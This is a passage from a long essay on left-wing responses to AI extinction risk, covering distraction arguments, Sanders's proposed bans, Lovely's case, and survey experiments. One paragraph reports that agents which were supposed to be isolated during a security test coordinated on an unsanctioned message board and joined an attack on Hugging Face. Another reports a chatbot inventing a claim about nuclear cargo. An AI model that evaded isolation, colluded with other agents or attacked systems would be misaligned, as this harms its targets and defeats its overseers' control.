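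Some invented numbers show how this dispute works. A lawyer who gives away $100,000 a year for 30 years gives $3 million. A 1 percent tax on $1 trillion of private wealth raises $10 billion a year. Suppose that one organizer's career makes such a tax more likely by one chance in 10,000, and that the tax lasts ten years. The organizer's expected contribution is

0.0001 × $10 billion × 10 = $10 million

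which beats the lawyer. At one chance in 100,000 it is $1 million, and the lawyer wins. Nobody can measure such a chance, so the case for the organizer depends on the kind of guess that Robinson calls "made-up" and "meaningless" when people use it to justify work on AI. He would probably object to counting contributions this way at all, since he thinks of social change as something people do together.

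Brian Berkey, a philosopher who defends effective altruism, has said that critics like Robinson disagree only about which actions do the most good. Robinson partly accepts this. He grants that someone could be a socialist effective altruist, and says he believes socialism is the best way to help people. But he objects to the movement as it exists, which he thinks spends its time debating how rich people should use their money.

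In 2022 Robinson also called the argument for AI risk "unpersuasive and stupid", and compared it to fearing that a realistic portrait might climb out of its frame. By September 2026 his magazine was more cautious. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* leaves open whether AI will cause extinction, and asks why private companies should have such power either way. The AI Now Institute, a research group that opposes the industry's plans, argues similarly in *Artificial Power* that those plans would disenfranchise the public whether or not the technology works well. Someone can therefore hold the socialist position without having any view about superintelligence.

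### Who directs the harm

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 led many left-wing writers to take up the subject. Brian Merchant, a journalist and historian of the Luddites, was hearing from people who wanted to know whether AI would kill them. Merchant (2026) answers in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* that it won't. He says that AI companies have supplied governments with machine-made kill lists, sold software meant to replace workers and allowed their systems to hack other companies. In his view, the machines did these things because people directed them to, so the public should worry about those people.

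That is true of the kill lists and the job cuts, but not of the hacking. In July 2026, during a security test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI deserves blame for letting this happen, but it didn't direct the attack.

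Merchant grants that the fear of extinction may help the movement against big tech, even though he thinks it is mistaken. The companies are much richer than they were in 2023, when their chief executives last made such warnings, and the public has since seen more of how they behave. Twelve days later, Merchant (2026) was less hopeful in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out*. He describes the story of doom displacing Donald Trump's story of national greatness, in which AI was to be officially named "super intelligence", and he expected Anthropic and OpenAI to benefit from the change. Both essays could be right, since a frightened public might join protests and still let the companies shape the rules.

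Branko Marcetic opens Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) with a near disaster that didn't involve superintelligence. A US military analyst used a chatbot to write a report on a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot made up a claim that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons, and American forces prepared to board it. Planes were in the air before officials checked the report and called off the operation. Marcetic doesn't dismiss the fear of rogue agents, but he thinks AI is dangerous now because institutions rely on it while it still makes errors. The example strongly supports his argument, because a war between two nuclear powers could kill hundreds of millions of people, and better-aligned machines would do little good if the Pentagon used them just as carelessly.

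The essayist Rebecca Solnit says that nobody has to wonder whether AI might destroy the world, because the companies are already burning enormous amounts of fossil fuel to run it. Solnit (2026), in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, cites a gas plant in Pecos County, Texas, that would power an Amazon data center with 7.65 gigawatts. Run without a break, such a plant would generate about 67 million megawatt-hours a year. At 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, a typical figure for gas, it would emit

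67 million × 0.4 ≈ 27 million tonnes

a year, or roughly as much as Denmark. That is a serious harm from a single project, and about half a percent of what the United States emits. It supports Solnit's claim that the damage has begun, but it is a different kind of damage from extinction, and a person can want to prevent both.

### Who counts as an expert

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She argues that journalists treat people who build AI as authorities on what it will do to humanity, and ignore its critics or put them in what she calls the "sceptics box". The science writer Philip Ball reports her complaint in a Prospect essay on the panic that followed Coxon's resignation. His example is a BBC interview in which Geoffrey Hinton said that a chance of extinction above 10 percent was "not unreasonable"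 and the presenter replied only, "Wow. Oh my god."

Ball thinks the industry has promoted a myth of brilliant men whose work nobody else can understand. As a result, he says, the companies set the terms of the debate. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warns in the same essay that rules based on a fantasy of the future would miss "where the real power lies".

Bender is right that one kind of expertise doesn't cover every question. Engineers know best how a model behaves in tests, but a caseworker may know more about what happens when a welfare office starts using it. Hinton's 10 percent is an informed guess, and an interviewer should have asked him where it came from. But nobody has any experience of superintelligence, including linguists and sociologists. Hinton also left Google in 2023 so he could speak more freely, which makes him an awkward example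 of the industry controlling the debate.

### What socialists want done

In *Tech billionaires, the AI threat and resistance*, Marty Hart-Landsberg lists what tech billionaires have won from government, including tax cuts, data center subsidies and more fossil fuel production. He concludes that working people need to organize against the billionaires.

Nuno Teles argues in Jacobin's *AI Isn’t Coming for Our Jobs. It’s Coming for Our Wages* (2026) that AI may create more jobs than it destroys in the short term. But he expects employers to use it to make work less skilled and worse paid unless workers fight over how it is used. He thinks the machines could take over drudgery under public control, and he doesn't want workers to smash them.

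Workers in the industry have another kind of power, because they can refuse to build things. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a program to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. The protest led Google to let the contract lapse, but Palantir took over much of the work. According to Marcetic, American officers relied on Palantir's Maven software to choose targets before a strike that killed scores of Iranian schoolgirls.

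Limits on data centers have more popular support. *With the backlash to data centers, Flock and AI glasses* (Merchant, 2026) describes a mass opposition that Silicon Valley refuses to recognize, and *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) says the opposition crosses party lines. Many rationalists would welcome such limits for their own reasons, since companies need data centers to train larger models.

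Antitrust law is where the two fears pull apart. Chiang wanted regulators to act against Google, Facebook and Amazon, which had escaped scrutiny because they didn't raise prices for consumers. More competitors would mean less power for each. But suppose that any company building superintelligence has a 2 percent chance of losing control of it. If five companies each build one, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them loses control is

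1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10 percent

Antitrust law can also make it harder for rival companies to agree to slow AI development. Someone who worries about both corporate power and AI risk might therefore prefer a few strictly regulated companies to many small ones.

The most ambitious proposals concern ownership. Bernie Sanders wants a public fund to take half the shares of the largest AI companies. A libertarian writer objects in Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) that a company doesn't owe people for learning from their work. Cecilia Rikap criticizes the plan from the left in *Yapay zekâ insanlığın bir ürünüdür*, a Turkish translation of her essay for Jacobin. She says that a share of the profits wouldn't give the public control, that the plan leaves out people in the rest of the world whose work trained the models, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google would still own the computers everyone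 depends on. Spencer Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and thinks it can't be left to oligarchs.

The economist Peter Dorman argues in Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026) that regulation alone won't work because AI changes too fast for outside regulators to keep up. He thinks public control has to operate inside the companies. But he doubts that a government stake would give the public much say, because people vote only every few years and officials make most decisions. He prefers purpose trusts, which own a company to serve a stated aim rather than investors. The founder of the clothing company Patagonia put its voting shares in such a trust in 2022. Under Dorman's plan, several trusts with different aims could each own AI companies.

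AI companies have already tried something like this. OpenAI began as a nonprofit with a duty to benefit humanity. In November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. A trust would face the same pressure unless it had a source of money that didn't depend on winning the race.

### The rationalist replies

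Many rationalists also blame competition between companies. Nate Soares said on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI never set out to make chatbots and are racing to build machines that exceed people at every mental task. In 2014 Alexander wrote "Meditations on Moloch", an essay about how competition forces people to sacrifice what they value. One of his examples is a factory owner who has to run a sweatshop because treating workers better would put the factory out of business.

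In a conversation with Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor in *AI may “kill all humans,” industry leaders say*, Merchant (2026) asked why companies keep building something they think could kill everyone. *The silent bomb*, an essay in the socialist journal *Links*, gives an answer that Soares could accept. It argues that when the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, they were admitting that none of them could stop alone, because any company that did would lose to the others. The essay takes this as a reason to change who owns the companies, while Soares takes it as a reason to forbid building such AI.

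Rationalists also reply that an AI nobody can control is dangerous whoever owns it. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if a powerful AI used the world's resources for its own ends and didn't care about people, "we tend to die as a side effect". Owning shares in such an AI would not protect anyone. But ownership affects whether anyone builds it, and how carefully. A public board with a veto could cancel a dangerous project that investors would insist on finishing, so the socialist remedy could still reduce the risk that Soares describes.

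How much nationalizing the AI companies would reduce the risk depends on the government. According to the Links essay, Trump called the companies' warnings a "hoax" and told people not to "kill the Golden Goose". If the United States nationalized the companies now, he would control them.

A socialist state might want superintelligent AI too. Commenters on Alexander's reply to Chiang said that bad incentives exist under every economic system, and one suggested that the real superintelligence might be a one-party dictatorship. In 1979 a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores that killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed bad meat. Many socialists would answer that the Soviet Union wasn't democratic, but a few ministers in Britain's elected Labour government secretly decided to build an atomic bomb in January 1947, the same month the government took the coal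 mines into public ownership. The ministers didn't want Britain to be without a weapon that other powers would have, even though they had no shareholders to please.

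## Leftists who take extinction risk seriously

Some people on the left accept the argument for AI risk and blame capitalism for making the danger worse. They think a company that has to beat its rivals will skimp on safety much as it does on wages, so the public should decide whether anyone builds superintelligence. Bernie Sanders has taken a version of this view to the US Senate.

### Lovely's argument

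Garrison Lovely (2024), a freelance journalist, first set out the position in full in *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, a cover story for Jacobin. In *My Cover Story in Jacobin* he says he spent five months on it and consulted three dozen people, including Yoshua Bengio, Eliezer Yudkowsky and several AI ethics researchers. He complained that socialists had plenty to say about biased software and automation but almost nothing about extinction. He argued that AI had alarmed legislators, who would listen to "certain techies" if nobody else took its progress seriously.

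His main evidence is how the companies behaved after ChatGPT appeared. Google, alarmed by a version of Microsoft's Bing that ran on OpenAI's technology, rushed out its own chatbot, Bard, although employees had called it "a pathological liar". Bard's release shows that pressure from a rival can override objections inside a company, though its errors threatened nobody's survival. DeepMind's founders, worried about what Google would do with their inventions, had already tried to break away in 2017, but they stayed after Google raised their pay.

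Lovely says that companies impose risks on people who never agreed to bear them. Some invented numbers show why a company might do this. Suppose that skipping a safety test earns a company $1 billion and adds a one in 1,000 chance of an accident that kills a million people. If each life counts as $10 million, the expected harm is

0.001 × 1,000,000 × $10 million = $10 billion

But a company worth $100 billion can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is

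0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million

On average the company gains $900 million by skipping the test, while the public loses $10 billion. Lawsuits therefore only weakly deter very large disasters, and they don't deter extinction at all, because nobody would be left to sue. This is a good argument for rules that apply before a company builds a dangerous system.

Competition alone is not an argument for socialism. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying is very safe, partly because governments certify the planes and investigate the crashes. Lovely argues for going further than regulation because of what companies want AI for. Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher at Open Philanthropy, told him that a perfectly efficient market economy would end up without people, who are "very inefficient creatures for making money". Markus Anderljung of GovAI, an AI safety think tank, told him that anyone worried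 about capitalism today should worry more about an economy run by AI systems trained to maximize profit.

Lovely concludes that the conflict is "capitalism versus humanity", with the companies on one side and civil society groups on the other. By his figures, companies invested more than $600 billion in AI from 2020 to 2022, while start-ups and nonprofits working on AI safety received $144 million in 2022. If the investment was spread evenly over the three years, that is about $1,400 for every dollar spent on safety. But the two sides are less separate than his slogan suggests. Much of the safety money came from Dustin Moskovitz's Facebook fortune, and Lovely himself once had a grant from an effective altruist fund for unrelated reporting. When he shared the essay on LessWrong, in *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism*, one reader called it the strongest case aimed at leftists they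 had seen, and hoped the references to effective altruism wouldn't put people off.

### From a pause to a full stop

For most of the time Lovely was writing his book *Obsolete*, published in September 2026, his main recommendation was that governments should "build a pause button", meaning the legal and technical tools to halt AI development if it became too dangerous. In *“Sam Altman Would Hate It.” My Book Obsolete is Available for Preorder* (2026), he explains that he chose this proposal because it wouldn't make him look naive. He now thinks the only adequate answer is to stop development.

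In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including co-founders of OpenAI and Anthropic, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Lovely had earlier proposed roughly the same thing. In *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence* (2026), he welcomed their statement but called a pause button "wholly inadequate". The disagreement matters less at first than he suggests, because stopping development, like pacing it, would require a government to count chips and inspect data centers. It would matter later, when somebody had to decide whether work could resume.

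His reasons have changed as well. He now describes the companies' goal as a machine that produces labor, so that owners would no longer need workers. In *OpenAI's Warning Shot Taught Us Something We Should Already Know* (2026) he calls this pursuit "democratically illegitimate", because it would affect everyone irreversibly and hardly anyone has had a say. This objection would hold even if p(doom) were zero, since an AGI that obeyed its owners perfectly could still leave everyone else without bargaining power.

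Lovely doesn't expect competition to produce even that much obedience. He thinks companies will do whatever alignment work helps them compete. They have a reason to fix a chatbot that insults customers, because it drives customers away, but a flaw that appears only once a system is powerful enough to resist correction doesn't hurt their business today.

Lovely calls his position "AI reform". He rejects both the sceptics' view that AI is mostly a scam and the hope that engineers can solve the problem by themselves. He wants the public to organize, and takes encouragement from the Nuclear Freeze movement of the 1980s, which he credits with changing Ronald Reagan's mind about arms control. The precedent is ambiguous, since the 1987 treaty that abolished a class of nuclear missiles also depended on Mikhail Gorbachev. Although *Obsolete* relies on mass organizing, it says little about the people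 who would do it. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) observes that Lovely looks at the subject from above, while other recent books start with workers.

### What Sanders has proposed

Sanders said a symposium with Geoffrey Hinton at Georgetown University made the "science-fiction fear" of AI running the world seem less outrageous to him, according to Fox News' *Sanders rails against AI*. He usually mentions this fear along with others. The subheading of his Wall Street Journal article, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, says that AI kills jobs, equality, connection, democracy "and maybe the human race".

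His first major bill on the subject joined these fears together. In March 2026 he and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a democratic socialist in the House of Representatives, announced a moratorium on new AI data centers. Under the terms in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), construction could resume only once the law ensured that

- AI is safe, including for "the future of humanity";
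- workers share in the economic gains;
- data centers don't raise electricity prices, harm communities or destroy the environment.

The bill would also stop American companies from exporting AI hardware to countries without similar safeguards.

Combining the conditions gives each group a reason to support the whole bill, but it also creates more opponents, since a senator who fears superintelligence might still oppose new rules on sharing profits. And companies could keep training models in their existing data centers.

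In September Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed permanently banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Sanders's office says in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that the agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere else.

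Sanders and Casar's definition of superintelligence needs work. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it includes any AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. That covers AGI too and, read strictly, might cover chatbots already on sale, which match or beat most people at many tasks. The definition also includes any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is closer to what they fear but much harder to test for.

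At the start of December, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency". Giella (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* that he conceded the experts' fears might be misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry". He also quoted Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction within a few decades, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. His argument is close to the rationalists' reasoning about expected deaths. A full case would also count the possible harms of a pause, such as delayed medical discoveries.

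Few prominent politicians have gone as far as Bernie Sanders. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban, and Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* describes him as standing apart from most of the left. In August, Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported that Democrats considering a run for president were avoiding his proposal for a pause. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, thought this was a mistake and warned that JD Vance might back a data center moratorium before they did. Candidates from both parties in the 2026 midterms were quicker to support a pause on data centers.

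### Campaigns that joined the two fears

The broadest early alliance formed around SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophic harm, and made them liable if they failed. It also provided for CalCompute, a public cloud to give researchers computing power. One co-sponsor was Economic Security California Action (2024), which also campaigns for a guaranteed income. Activists, scientists, AI workers, actors and unions supported the bill, according to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*. A post on the EA Forum, *SB 1047 was vetoed*, counts more than 4,000 calls to the governor's office and over 7,000 signatures on a petition from Accountable Tech, which campaigns against the power of big tech companies.

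Google, Meta and OpenAI fought the bill, as Lovely wrote in The Guardian, and eight Democrats in Congress asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. Lovely blamed industry pressure in *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (Jacobin, 2024). Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it covered only the largest models and ignored smaller ones put to risky uses. Some critics who focus on present harms had made a similar complaint. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute told Lovely that a size threshold in President Biden's order on AI was a "massive carveout".

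The alliance got part of what it wanted a year later, when Newsom signed SB 53, a weaker law that makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It also protects whistleblowers and starts planning for CalCompute. Whistleblower protection is an obvious common cause, since Timnit Gebru and GovAI had both called for it.

Campaigns against data centers have won far more. By March 2026 more than 100 American communities had imposed moratoriums, and in the November midterms voters passed 46 of 47 measures to restrict construction. Many of these voters were probably thinking about electricity bills, water or noise. These restrictions may still slow the training of larger models, but a company that one county turns away can often build in the next, so local bans are an unreliable defense against superintelligence.

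An older campaign, against autonomous weapons, attracted a similar mix of people. The Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risk, persuaded Hinton, Elon Musk and the left-wing linguist Noam Chomsky to sign the same letter asking for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Joy Buolamwini, known for exposing racial bias in face recognition, also supports a ban. But the United States, Russia and Israel opposed new international law on the weapons, and militaries have kept developing them.

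The institute's next big letter divided the two groups. In March 2023 it asked AI laboratories to pause the training of more powerful systems for six months, which they did not do. The letter cited a paper by Gebru, Emily Bender and colleagues that describes language models as "stochastic parrots", which string words together without understanding their meaning. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors replied that the letter dwelt too much on imaginary future minds, and that regulators should address the exploitation of workers and companies' secrecy.

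Lovely traces some of this hostility to older grievances. Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a letter supporting Gebru after she left the company in 2020, but Hinton, who worked there, did not. Years later he told CNN that her concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Deborah Raji, who studies flawed and discriminatory AI systems, told Lovely that the people worried about extinction also have far more money and power, which lets them push their agenda more directly. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has admitted that some people who work on long-term AI policy ignore or minimize immediate harms. People treated this way have good reason to hesitate before joining a coalition, whatever the merits of its bill.

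### The objection from the left

Many left-wing critics think that Sanders is repeating the industry's own story. In late April 2026 he hosted a panel on AI's existential threat with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, the AI researcher David Krueger and two Chinese scholars. Bender and Hanna (2026) played and mocked clips of the panel in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of their podcast. Their guest was Nathalie Maréchal, a technology policy researcher at Northeastern University. Hanna is director of research at Gebru's institute, DAIR.

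Maréchal had recently attended Sanders's event with leaders of unions for nurses, teachers, flight attendants and auto workers, and thought it was excellent. Like Merchant, she complained that the panel blamed AI for what people do. She said nobody talks about nuclear weapons as if they made their own decisions. She is right that people build and deploy these systems, but Sanders's bill holds those people responsible, since it would imprison people and dissolve companies. People can also be responsible for something they can't control once they have released it.

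Tegmark told the panel that a visit to the zoo shows what happens to less intelligent species. Hanna questioned whether intelligence is what leads one species to dominate another, and Bender pointed out that viruses and bacteria can kill people too. The zoo comparison is a poor argument, for roughly the reason Hanna gives. But Bender's example is not reassuring, because it means something could be deadly without being smarter than people.

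Bender also doubted the comparison with arms control, because nuclear treaties bind governments, while an AI treaty would have to restrain private companies. But the Chemical Weapons Convention already restrains private companies by requiring its members to regulate private chemical plants and let inspectors visit them.

Maréchal's most practical worry is about allies. Effective altruists oppose the right-wing tech billionaires, so progressives assume that effective altruists must be friends. She says that they are also putting money into congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks, which makes the assumption convenient. That is a good reason to ask who pays an expert. It isn't a reason to reject a bill that would be worth passing anyway, and progressives in Congress face larger sums on the other side. Groups aligned with the AI and cryptocurrency industries spent $127 million on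 the 2026 primaries, according to Politico figures in The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?*

Another of Maréchal's criticisms applies more to Lovely than to Sanders. She thinks machines can't replace most of what workers do, and that Silicon Valley presents the idea as wonderful, terrible and inevitable all at once. In his book, Lovely takes the prospect of total replacement very seriously. But he rejects the claim that it is inevitable, which he considers the industry's most useful delusion, so he and Maréchal at least agree that the public can refuse it.

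Jason Linkins, who wrote the New Republic piece, takes the danger more seriously than the podcasters but doubts that a ban could work, because he expects companies to move abroad and China to take advantage. He would rather regulate AI like nuclear weapons. This differs less from a ban than it sounds, because the law already forbids private citizens to build nuclear weapons, and Sanders's office says the bill's prison terms resemble the existing ones for doing so. Linkins is right that an American ban would achieve little for long without China, which is why the bill calls for international agreements.

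### The fear of a partisan cause

Some people who worry about extinction want to keep their distance from the left for a different reason. They think conservatives may reject AI safety on principle if voters come to see it as a left-wing cause. A LessWrong post, *AI safety can't afford a second cause*, argues that this happened to climate change because fossil fuel companies worked to make the issue look left-wing and climate activists helped them by campaigning on other causes too. The post compares AI safety advocates who comment on housing policy to an astronomer who discovers an asteroid heading for Earth and then tweets about zoning. It argues that advocates should fight for chip controls, licensing and treaties, and keep their other opinions to themselves.

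Under this rule, Sanders's superintelligence bill would be acceptable, but not his data center bill, which ties human survival to workers' incomes and power prices. One argument for the rule is that a treaty needs 67 Senate votes if all 100 senators are present, and neither party has held 67 seats since the 1960s. A president can make some international agreements without the Senate, but the next president can abandon them.

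Several commenters disagreed with the post. One thought that keeping away from the left had already done harm, because people worried about AI joined AI companies with too little suspicion of the profit motive. This commenter expected AI to kill everyone through a dictatorship, and wanted the safety movement to worry much more about who holds power. Another pointed out that about half the prospective voters of Reform UK, a right-wing British party, favor action on the climate, so the American pattern isn't universal.

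Defenders of the bipartisan approach mention Senator Josh Hawley and Governor Ron DeSantis as potential Republican allies, and Sanders himself attended a conference on AI in September 2026 alongside Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former adviser. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), which reports this, still considered his bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. But a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind endorsed the bill by name.

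People on the left can also fear polarization over AI. A lifelong campaigner for economic equality writes in *The current AI strategic landscape* that a left-right split over AI would mean "a lot of trouble", but also wants everyone to work honestly for what they believe. Honesty seems a better plan than hiding left-wing views, since opponents would soon notice Sanders's views on billionaires.

Unions might offer a way around the problem, because they have members who vote for both parties. An effective altruist argues in *I see a contradiction in EA thinking on AI and politics* that the movement's natural partner is organized labor, "whether left or right", and that organized labor will always be larger than a group like PauseAI, which campaigns only on AI. In May 2026 Lovely reported that Google DeepMind's employees in Britain had voted to unionize, and that they weren't doing it for higher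 pay.

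## Does talk of extinction draw attention from present harms?

Critics who won't campaign alongside people worried about extinction often give the reason that attention to extinction risk leaves less attention, money and law-making for the harms AI causes now. People can check this distraction claim against surveys, grants and laws, whereas much of the dispute between rationalists and their critics concerns values or machines that don't exist yet.

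### The claim in 2023

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Soon afterwards Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, called the fear of extinction a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" and said it was hijacking attention from the problem that regulation needs to solve. Deborah Raji, who studies bias in AI, said that a "sci-fi narrative" distracts from problems people could start work on today. In June the editors of the journal Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, had already warned in May against science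 fiction presented as science.

Malay Mail (2023) reports that Whittaker instead put her hopes in privacy laws and labour organizing, and thought meaningful regulation would come from the people most at risk of harm. Her worry is best read as one about who gets to define the problem. The engineers who build AI are the obvious people to consult if the problem is a rogue superintelligence, but workers are if it is surveillance at work.

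People outside the left have made this claim too. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that speculation about the future shouldn't crowd out present problems. The neuroscientist Blake Richards and three colleagues described in the magazine Noema how this could happen. Human attention is finite, they wrote, and people take cues from one another about where to direct it, so a whole society can end up focusing on the same thing.

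The distraction claim combines four claims that need different evidence:

- **Public concern.** People who hear about extinction worry less about present harms.
- **News coverage.** Journalists report less on present harms.
- **Money and talent.** Donors and researchers who would have worked on present harms work on extinction instead.
- **Law.** Legislators pass fewer or weaker rules against present harms.

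Any of these could be true without the others. A smaller share of attention also doesn't have to mean less attention. Suppose that total attention to AI doubles from 100 units to 200, and that the share for present harms falls from 80 percent to 50 percent. Attention to present harms goes from

0.80 × 100 = 80

to

0.50 × 200 = 100

so it rises by a quarter while its share falls. Rationalists often stop there, but the rise doesn't refute the distraction claim either. ChatGPT would have made people pay more attention to AI even if nobody had mentioned extinction. If total attention would have reached 180 units anyway, with 80 percent still going to present harms, they would have received 144 units, and talk of extinction cost them 44. If the total would only have reached 110, they would have received 88, and talk of extinction gained them 12. What matters is what would have happened otherwise,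 and most of the evidence can't show that.

### What people worry about

An experiment with a control group can show whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in all. The first, in February 2024, used 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, used 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, used 4,800 Americans.

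Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, divided the participants in each experiment into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to human survival. Another read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and the control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various problems, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. Not every experiment included all three ratings.

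The extinction headlines did frighten people a little. On a scale from 1 to 5, they raised the rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The distraction claim predicts that the same headlines would lower the ratings for immediate harms. Their effects on those ratings were:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
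|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they occur | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occur | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

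A low p-value means chance alone would rarely produce a change this large. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual threshold of 5 percent, 69 tests would produce three or four false positives on average, even if the headlines had no effect.

Six of the seven changes run counter to the distraction claim, though only one of the six is clearly larger than chance would explain. The seventh, a fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harms, narrowly misses statistical significance. The third experiment, meant partly as a check on the first two, found a slight rise instead. Averaged together, the two results give a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. The paper's title is therefore a little too confident, since the data make a large loss of concern unlikely but don't rule out a small one. Participants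 in the third experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, regardless of what they had read.

A bigger limitation is that participants saw five headlines once and gave their opinions straight afterwards, while the distraction claim is about years of coverage. The experiments also measured stated concern rather than funding or legislation. A person can give ten problems the top score on a rating scale, but newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, treats the result as evidence against the distraction of individuals but leaves open the effects on political agendas, funding and regulation. Hoes herself makes a weaker claim than her paper's title. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI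 Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she says only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, people saw four messages picked at random and chose the most and the least compelling. Jobs ranked first and children second. Existential risk ranked last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

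Trippenbach and colleagues are advocates. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to get the public to act on AI risk, and a third works for Blue State, a campaign agency. They think extinction is a real danger and hope that anger about jobs and children will produce laws that also guard against it. Their results support the kind of campaign they favor, which is a reason for some caution. They also tested only three messages per theme, and one odd message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, lowered the overall result for the mental health theme.

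Still, if extinction is the subject least likely to move the public, it is unlikely to distract people from concerns about jobs and children. The test is weaker evidence about ministers and donors, who can shift money and change laws without public support. People who campaign on present harms might also dislike the plan that Trippenbach and colleagues draw from the test, which is to use those campaigners' causes to win support for a different one.

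### Searches and headlines

The effect of news coverage is harder to test because researchers can't keep the news from a control group. Late in 2023 a researcher in AI governance looked instead at Google searches, Twitter followers, grants and new policies. The researcher disclosed having closer professional ties to people worried about extinction than to AI ethics scholars.

The search data, which began in January 2022, covered harms such as algorithmic bias, critics such as Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, and organizations such as the Algorithmic Justice League, founded by Joy Buolamwini. A statistical model estimated how interest in extinction affected interest in each of these, after allowing for general interest in AI. When searches about extinction rose by one standard deviation, a typical swing, searches for Bender rose by 0.4 standard deviations and searches for the Algorithmic Justice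 League by 0.3. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3 and searches for AI ethics by 0.1. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

The model works only if nothing else was raising or lowering both kinds of search at the same time. That is hard to believe for spring 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and AI was in the news every day. The researcher called the evidence weak. The fall in searches for copyright, the worst result for present harms, is hard to interpret because people search for the term for many reasons besides AI.

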